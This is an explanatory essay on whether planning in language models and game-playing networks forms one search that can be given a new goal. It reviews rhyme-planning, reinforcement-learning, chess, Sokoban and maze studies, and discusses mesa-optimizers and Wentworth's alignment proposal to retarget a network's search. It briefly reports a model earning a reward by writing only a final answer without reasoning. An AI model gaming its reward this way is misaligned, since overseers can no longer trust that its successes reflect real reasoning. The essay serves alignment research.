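In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter test and applied it to models of several sizes. A model passes if its internal representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and shapes the words in between, which they call backward planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next in any case, so this isn't backward planning.

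One study tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and the largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. In a similar task, the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their errors didn't always come from failing to find the answer.

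Inside the models, features for "accountant" activated others that promoted "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word, the models did worse on "an" cases. When they made these features five times as active, models that had failed, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did much better. These mid-sized models therefore had the beginnings of the mechanism but didn't use it reliably.

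Rhyming couplets showed the limits of this ability. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. It began the second line with little planning, then used the last word of the first line to find a rhyme near the end. Changing its features for the rhyme sound changed the final word about 40 per cent of the time, which showed forward planning. But the rewritten line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had, so the model showed no clear backward planning. Occasionally it prepared a short phrase such as "in the night", and larger models did this more often.

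### Size alone doesn't settle where the plan is

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took second lines that the models had written for rhyming couplets, removed the last word, and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" had followed a line ending in "brick". If the model still produced a rhyme such as "trick", the rest of the second line must have led up to it. This happened more often than chance in every model, and more often in larger models and those trained to follow instructions.

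They also changed the models' internal activity at the end of the first line, for example to make a model rhyme with "light" after a line ending in "wing". The models then wrote a different second line that led up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen had found no such effect in Qwen3, possibly because they altered selected rhyme features, whereas Maar and colleagues shifted all of the activity at one position. Altering the activity on the last word is also similar to changing the word itself, so a model that looks back at that word as it writes would respond to the change without having planned ahead.

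Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities. They trained simple classifiers to predict the second line's rhyming word from the model's activity at the line break. In three model families, the larger models carried more information about the rhyme there. The models might not use this information, so they also patched in activity from a poem with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the other poem's rhyme.

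| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3-1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, it moved the rhyme information from the last word to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. The other models continued to use the rhyming word directly. Each figure comes from only five pairs of poems, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be sampling error.

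Larger models therefore have more information about what comes next, and sometimes a new way to use it. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't use it the way the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did, so something else about the models' design or training must matter too. Ma and Rui also tried to predict words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text from the models' internal activity, but did no better than they would have by guessing common words. So whatever planning the models do for rhymes, they don't do it constantly.

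### Planning on top of rules

The evidence favours the view that models add planning to their existing rules rather than replacing them, a distinction that is crucial to the argument. In the "accountant" task, switching off the planning features hurt the models' performance when the right word was "an" but had almost no effect when it was "a". The models seem to have kept a simple rule of writing "a", which is usually right, and added planning for the exceptions. Even in the "an" cases, only a small part of the influence on the answer passed through the planning features.

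Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise planned rhymes and used lookup tables to add numbers. The Transformer Circuits Thread study also tested the model on medical questions where it had to suggest what else to ask a patient. In a simple case, it used the symptoms to infer a likely diagnosis, then used the diagnosis to choose another symptom to check. In a harder case, it appeared to use many heuristics in parallel, some more medically sound than others.

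Planning isn't unified either. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in one Gemma model that carried most of the information about a planned rhyme. When the model planned the answer to a question, those heads contributed little and a different head was important. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for choosing "a" or "an" and for writing couplets, and describe the result as "piecemeal planning abilities". Their explanation, which resembles the quantization model, is that a model learns to plan for a task when doing so reduces its loss enough. Common and important tasks therefore come first, and a larger model has room for more of them.

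This is close to the opposite of what the unification premise predicts. The circuits do share a layout, in which a feature for the planned word activates other features that prepare for it. An even larger model might merge the circuits, but these studies found more planning as models grew from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and did not find a shared planner.

The studies also tested very small plans. Choosing "an" before "accountant" requires the model to look one word ahead, and a model can rhyme well without weighing many alternatives. A model might have a general search procedure but not use it on such easy tasks. But even on star graphs, which do require planning, Xu and colleagues found that larger models looked ahead little further than smaller ones.

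None of this work covers the strongest current models. The 2026 studies applied new methods to open models from 2024 and 2025, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. The largest model anyone patched had 70 billion parameters. As models have grown since then, their architectures have also changed. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the quantization model to argue that an architecture able to express more kinds of computation will gain more from the same growth, because it can learn skills that a standard transformer can't.

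Training may also have held back planning in these models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning backwards is hard to learn because each task needs its own version, so models first learn simpler ways to reduce their loss. They also point to the training signal that Bachmann and Nagarajan criticised, in which the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a". A model that learns from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, has to continue from its mistakes and may face more pressure to plan.

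## What training on harder questions changes in language models

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model learns from its own answers. Developers now rely heavily on it to improve reasoning, mostly using math and programming problems that a computer can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, usually writing out its reasoning. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code through tests. Training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. As in the 2019 argument, the reward depends on the answer, not on how the model reached it.

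### Why a problem has to be within reach

A widely used method called GRPO scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

The reward rᵢ is 1 if attempt i is right and 0 if wrong, r̄ is the average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

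If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has only about a 0.8 per cent chance of containing a success, compared with 57 per cent for a problem it solves once in ten. A problem that is too hard to be useful at the start of training can become useful once the model has improved on easier ones, so difficulty has to rise in step with ability.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts, then trained copies of the model on each group. Problems of medium difficulty helped most. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set, which also included the hard ones.

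Hard problems helped so little partly because the rare successes were often lucky. On one geometry problem, the model earned the reward by writing only the answer, 40, without any reasoning. A single success among eight attempts scores about 2.65, so training strongly reinforces whatever produced it, including a shortcut. Training on hard problems did produce growth in 35 reasoning features that didn't grow at other difficulties, while only five were unique to easy problems and four to medium ones. But hard problems also often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened surface patterns, such as the letters that name points in geometry.

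The researchers then rewrote the hard problems so that each gave the original answer and asked for one of the numbers in the original question. Accuracy on one test was 26.5 per cent after training on the rewritten problems, compared with 15.8 per cent after training on the originals. The same material was more useful once the model could reach a solution. But reaching a solution may not be enough, because *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model can learn any problem on which it sometimes earns a reward.

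### Many attempts, before and after training

A model could score higher after reinforcement learning because it has learned a new method or because it uses an old one more often. To tell these apart, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem before and after training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

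Suppose a test has two problems. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each in 5 per cent of attempts. The trained model solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it has enough attempts.

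Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 per cent. In a separate test on 30 problems from a 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

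Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard word problems that it had occasionally solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps a model find correct reasoning more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. If that is right, this stage of training selects among methods the model already has. It would favour a general search if earlier training had produced one, but wouldn't create one.

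*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small test on 30 problems. Reinforcement learning improved a 14-billion-parameter model's results with up to 16 attempts per problem, but with 64 attempts, the base model solved more problems than the trained one.

Yuan and colleagues point out, in a post about their own experiments, that the measure leaves little room for improvement where the base model already does well. On one of the tests that Yue and colleagues used, the base model's pass@256 was 96.2 per cent, so a trained model could not have solved many more problems.

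Results on other tasks give more support to the idea that training creates new abilities. *KARL* (2026) trained a model as an agent that works through a task over many steps. The trained model's best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen. That is a large improvement, but in tests by Yue and colleagues, base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they found the limit of what a model could solve, showed it written solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement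 learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the written solutions came from a teacher model, which may have supplied the new methods.

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let the trained model overtake the base model, although in their run pass@256 was still falling when training stopped after 450 steps.

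### Better steps and new combinations

A model can gain an ability that looks new just by becoming more reliable at each step. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it solves the whole problem about 12 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on solvable parts lets a model build chains of reasoning that were absent before.

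This arithmetic suggests that part of the dispute is about how to describe the same result, since training sharpens the individual steps and the complete solution is new. It could also explain the sudden jumps in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), where models training on hard programming tasks made almost no progress for a long time and then improved abruptly. The researchers interpret the jumps as the discovery of new procedures. But in the 20-step example, raising the reliability of each step from 70 to 90 per cent raises the overall success rate from 0.08 to 12 per cent without any new procedure.

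Other experiments test whether models learn to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model functions that transform strings of text. One function might reverse a string and another might add a letter. The model learned to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including longer ones, after reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did ordinary next-token training on the same data.

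Two other experiments support the idea that models need practice with combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that including two-part problems in training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately mostly failed when a problem required both. They also scored close to zero on most problems that called for a new kind of strategy.

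*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* gives stronger evidence of new abilities, because the researchers controlled all of the model's earlier training. They trained a transformer from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The resulting model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), another controlled study, found real gains with 128 attempts per problem only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were difficult but within reach.

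Training on harder questions can therefore extend what a model can do. But combining skills isn't necessarily search. In the string experiment, the question names the functions, so the model has to carry out a procedure but doesn't have to choose one.

### The same kind of problem with more steps

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, come closest to testing whether harder questions change a model's method. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems in arithmetic that wraps round at 11. In "evaluation" problems, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations, and has to find the result. In "inversion" problems, it is given the operations and the result, and has to find the starting number.

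The model could learn two methods. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation. Backward reasoning starts from the end and undoes the operations, which suits inversion. The researchers taught some copies of the model only one method and others both, using problems with two to five steps. They then applied reinforcement learning, either on problems of the same length or on problems with six to nine steps. The table gives percentage accuracy on the longer problems.

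| Methods taught | Problem type | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

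Training on harder problems improved a model's existing backward reasoning on inversion problems from 38.9 to 96 per cent, but only when the training problems were longer than those the model had already practised. A model that knew both methods also learned within about 40 training steps which to use for each type of problem.

A model taught only forward reasoning did no better on long inversion problems after training on them, and it developed no new method. It answered 11 per cent correctly, close to the 9 per cent expected from guessing among the 11 possible answers, so many of its rewards were probably luck. But it also developed no new method from training on shorter inversion problems, which it solved about 60 to 65 per cent of the time. This is direct evidence against the idea that difficulty creates new methods, though it comes from one small model and fairly short training runs.

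The same researchers tested problems that chained several parts together. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if the model had already seen two-part examples. They note that this conflicts with the string experiment, where the model learned to combine functions during reinforcement learning. The results may differ because this model had to make a larger jump, starting with at least three parts, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that even simple combinations were enough.

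### Backtracking, checking and subgoals

A model that writes out its reasoning can search openly, and some models do. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for four habits in written reasoning:

- Backtracking: dropping an approach that isn't working.
- Verification: checking an intermediate result.
- Subgoal setting: breaking the problem into smaller steps.
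- Backward chaining: working back from the goal.

Researchers gave two language models identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models had 3 billion parameters and began at a similarly low level. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent accuracy, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B reached 30 per cent.

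Before this training, Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model used them more than the small one, but it still rarely backtracked. In Qwen, verification and backtracking became more common as its scores rose, while the small Llama showed little of either throughout.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the improvement by first training Llama on example solutions that contained them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with the habits but wrong answers worked equally well. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless tokens left Llama at about 30 to 35 per cent, so longer text alone didn't help.

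The harder task therefore rewarded search, but the model needed some of the habits before training. When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Late in training, Qwen often stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one expression after another until it found the answer.

This is search in the narrower sense, but cruder than the search Wentworth expected. Wentworth's argument for a retargetable search relied on splitting problems into smaller ones, whereas training here favoured trial and error. The small size of the Countdown puzzles may explain why. Four numbers allow at most 7,680 expressions, counting every order, choice of operations and placement of brackets, and a model can rule out many of them quickly. Six numbers allow about 31 million, which would make subgoals more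 useful.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and problems whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a × b) + (c × d) before deeply nested ones. They remained unreliable on expressions in which each operation needs the result of the one to its right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)). They had learned more than a list of answers, but their success still depended on the structure of the solution.

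### Whether the habits carry across subjects

If a model used one search procedure for many subjects, practice in one should improve its performance in others, provided it knew enough about them. Habits the model writes out, such as "That didn't work, so try something else", seem well suited to this kind of transfer because they make sense in algebra, programming or travel planning. But the model also needs to know what to try next and how to recognise success, and that knowledge may differ from subject to subject.

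Gandhi and colleagues found some evidence that the four habits transfer from general mathematics to Countdown, a number puzzle, although the two subjects are close. They took mathematical web pages that contained the habits, rewrote them as worked solutions, and trained Llama further on them. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama performed about as well as Qwen. A control version trained on mathematical pages without the habits improved little. Gandhi and colleagues expect that which habits training strengthens will depend heavily on the task.

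Yuan and colleagues found that a model that had learned to combine functions in one task could do so in another without practising combinations there, as long as it knew the new task's basic skills. This is close to what unification predicts, but the model transferred the ability to apply known operations in sequence, with no goal to search for.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) gives evidence against the argument. Training on easy planning problems helped models with harder ones presented in the same way, but the benefit was almost zero, and sometimes negative, when the same procedures were presented in a different form. This is a serious difficulty for unified search, because it should work even better across two presentations of one problem than across two subjects.

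In the experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the model that knew both methods kept them separate and learned which to use for each type of problem. This was sensible, since each method was nearly perfect on its own type, but it is the opposite of unification. So good results in many subjects can come from choosing well among several specialised methods.

### Easy questions as preparation for hard ones

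If difficulty changes a model's method, training on easy questions should leave it poorly prepared for hard ones. In 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI found otherwise. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after giving them easy examples, hard examples or none. They measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

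(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

If a model scores 50 per cent on a test with no examples, 58 with easy ones and 60 with hard ones, the easy examples give 80 per cent of the improvement that the hard ones do. In the experiments this share was usually between 70 and 100 percent. The questions covered school and university science, general knowledge and arithmetic, and the models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The share was lower when the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test was very large. It was 57 per cent when the examples came from third-grade science, for children of about eight, and the test used university questions.

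Hase and colleagues concluded that easy examples bring out knowledge and skills the model already has. They used at most a few hundred examples, and in some tests they put about ten in the prompt instead of training on them, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Training on that scale was unlikely to build a new search procedure, however hard the examples were. The result therefore shows that a model doesn't need hard examples to use its abilities on hard questions, but it provides little evidence about whether hard questions helped form those abilities during the much longer training that came before.

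Later work found weaker transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated questions by the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. The model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly when θ equals β, and a 73 per cent chance when θ is one unit higher than β.

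Kordi and colleagues divided six sets of questions into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on one level at a time. The models improved most on levels close to the one they were trained on. They improved less on more distant levels, and some did worse than they had with no extra training. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not prepare a model for the whole range.

These experiments trained models on correct answers. Studies that used reinforcement learning disagree about how difficult the training problems should be. Kordi and colleagues cite one in which the hardest problems worked best and another in which training on easy tasks alone could do better than training on the full range. In reinforcement learning, a problem's usefulness depends on how often the model being trained solves it, so the hardest problem that is useful for one model may be too hard for another.

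The ratings also raise a problem for the idea that harder questions select for search. Difficulty for language models had little relation to most human measures of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps in the solution had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems and 0.49 on another. Developers who choose questions because people or models find them hard may therefore not be choosing questions that require more steps or more search.

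## Whether learned look-ahead forms one search that accepts any goal

Some trained networks clearly look ahead. The graph networks of Saparov and colleagues explore every branch to find the one that contains the goal, and some language models choose a rhyme before they write the words that lead up to it. But a network could have a different mechanism for each kind of problem, in which case it would have no unified search. Three tests help to tell these possibilities apart:

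- Separation: does the network represent its goal apart from the machinery that works towards it?
- Redirection: if researchers change only that representation, does the network work competently towards the new goal?
- Sharing: does the same search serve different kinds of task?

Redirecting a network is convincing evidence of one search that accepts any goal only if the goal is new to the network, since Gibson and colleagues could redirect a network that merely retrieved stored rules. Likewise, a part shared across tasks is convincing evidence only if it is a search, unlike the addition table that Claude 3.5 Haiku reused across subjects.

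The most detailed evidence comes from networks that play games, where researchers know the rules and can check whether a plan works.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network alone chooses a move in a single forward pass and still plays very well, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine its activity one square at a time.

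The researchers wanted positions where rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those that a weaker network could solve, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move.

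To test whether Leela used that later move, Jenner and colleagues took its activity on a slightly altered board, such as one with a piece added or removed, and patched it into its run on the original board one square at a time. They chose alterations that changed Leela's answer but had little effect on the weaker network.

Patching the square of the later move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right answer by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The square of the immediate move and the altered square also mattered. Patching the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

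One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. When the researchers set the single number controlling that connection to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect. A simple classifier predicted the later move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random parameters.

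This is strong evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which search in the narrower sense requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles that had two roughly equal first moves. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak.

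Cruz still couldn't rule out that Leela recognises memorised sequences, such as a knight sacrifice followed by a rook checkmate. The square of the later move would then matter even if the network never computed where each move leads. But the layer-12 head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it comes at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, so at least Leela doesn't need a separate mechanism for each depth.

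But even within chess, Leela's look-ahead seems to consist of several specialised parts that matter in different positions. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, especially if checkmate follows. Another head matters more in longer lines without checkmate. In some kinds of puzzle, no single head stood out.

None of these experiments applied the redirection test. To do that, researchers would have to find Leela's representation of winning and replace it with that of another aim, such as losing all its pieces as quickly as possible. If Leela then played well toward the new aim, it would have a retargetable search.

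### When other rules override the look-ahead

Redirecting a search is useful only if the search determines what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that Leela's search sometimes doesn't determine its move. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the network finally chose a different one.

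The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Patching and the layer-12 head had similar effects to before, and a classifier could identify the later move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. But 87.3 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers usually replaced these solutions with quieter moves.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play. They shifted the network's activity at layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved. So the preference for safety helps in some positions, as one would expect of a rule learned from ordinary games.

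The training objective doesn't explain Leela's mistakes. When the researchers ran the tree search that produces Leela's training targets on these positions, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the winning move, so the loss would have favoured that move if the positions had appeared in training. Leela therefore has both look-ahead and heuristics, and the heuristics sometimes override the look-ahead in unfamiliar positions. If an engineer gave the look-ahead a new goal, the old heuristics might still determine the move.

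### Editing plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of the rules. The network runs its three layers three times before every move, keeping its internal state throughout. Unlike an ordinary transformer, it can therefore use the same search mechanism repeatedly.

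For each square, a simple classifier could read whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

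Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They added the internal pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, with those for random patterns of similar strength.

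| Layer edited | Player's route: learned pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: learned pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

These results show that the plans control the moves, but not that the goal can change. The network was still putting every box on a target, and the edit changed only the route it took.

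Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the parameters of a similar network to see how it builds its plans. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. In many of them, called path channels, a high number means a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

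The planning works roughly as follows:

1. The network marks the first few squares of possible routes next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Learned parameters extend each route one square at a time, preferring to go straight on but turning if necessary.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another can take its place.
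4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

This is search in the wide sense and, since routes compete, arguably in the narrower sense too. The network also partly passes the separation test, because the channels that mostly record target locations are separate from those that hold the plan. When a new puzzle has targets in different places, the network finds routes to them. It trained on boards ten squares wide, but after the researchers made the parameters that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, it solved a puzzle on a board 40 squares wide.

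The network can therefore accept new target squares, but not necessarily a new kind of goal. The parameters that start routes at the targets are fixed, so an engineer who wanted the network to hide boxes behind walls, for example, would probably have to change those parameters as well as the record of where the targets are.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents do exist, which Hubinger and colleagues could only predict in 2019. As evidence, they cite the network's planning process and its learned measure of value, by which it favours routes with larger numbers in the path channels. This measure differs from the training reward, which deducts 0.1 points for each step, because the path channels don't record a route's length. The network usually picks short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take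 the longer of two routes.

Whether the network fits the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer depends on how explicit its objective has to be. Its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the process, and no part of the network represents that preference as a goal. But the network constructs plans, rejects those that fail and acts on the result. Calling it a mesa-optimizer seems reasonable, as long as the label isn't taken to imply that it could plan anything except Sokoban.

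### A maze network with more than one goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues came closer to changing a goal. Their network moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, much like the imagined agent that learned to seek red objects instead of doors.

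The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese. Editing them sent the mouse towards other squares, but only some of the time. They describe the network's representation of its goal as redundant and distributed, which may be why the edits gave only partial control. Control is also limited because changing where the network represents the cheese doesn't remove its tendency to head for the corner.

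This network therefore only partly passes the separation and redirection tests. The edits also don't show whether it searches for a route or follows local rules that usually lead towards a marked square.

None of the three game networks could pass the sharing test, because each learned only one game. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network that played a version of Pac-Man, but this was a separate network, so the finding doesn't show that one search can serve several games. A proper test would train one network on several games, disable the search it used in one, and check whether its planning failed in the others. In language models, which learn many tasks, Maar and colleagues found that planned rhymes and planned answers relied on different attention heads.

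### Retargeting the search

Wentworth expects more unity than this in capable systems, because a search that works through subproblems has to accept many different goals. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed to use this to make AI systems safe:

1. Find the network's internal concept for whatever its developers want it to aim at, such as what the user intends.
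2. Find the search and the place where it receives its goal.
3. Write the concept into that place.

The proposal assumes that the network has a retargetable search and that its concepts correspond well enough to human ones. Wentworth argues that if both are true, the proposal removes the danger of a network pursuing a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. The developers would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth thinks the method is too fragile for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. The developers would probably also have to repeat the procedure during training, starting while the search was only partly formed.

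Rohin Shah objected that finding a good plan depends mostly on generating candidates rather than choosing between them. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, though it might compare a million. In the toy model's terms, picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits, and comparing a million candidates supplies only 20 of them. The part that proposes the candidates has to supply the other 312. If training has tuned that part to the old goal, changing the goal used in the final comparison will only yield the best of a million unsuitable plans.

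Wentworth replied, much as he had to Vendrov, that a good search can generate heuristics for new goals. Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole system is a search with a single permanent goal, so training would tend to fill it with heuristics that suit only that goal. In the other, the search is a subroutine, and the rest of the system repeatedly gives it new problems. Wentworth had the subroutine in mind, which left Shah unsure what an engineer was supposed to retarget.

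Wentworth's answer was to replace only the goal of the "outermost call" and let the search set the rest. Suppose a system calls its search to plan a holiday, the search calls itself to book a flight, and that call makes another to find a passport. If an engineer replaced the goal of every call with "do what the user wants", no call would look for the passport.

Shah accepted this as a plausible design and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but still expected real systems to be much more specialised. Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, and listed tasks a colleague had taken on, from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to shipping books abroad by Christmas. Yet Wentworth also thinks most people mostly "operate out of cache", which sounds closer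 to Shah's view.

Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to argue that highly efficient search can't be very general. Stockfish's tree search could in principle pursue any goal, such as having as many pawns as possible. But its evaluation rules estimate the chance of winning, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for the new goal. Someone would have to replace both, probably through a new round of learning.

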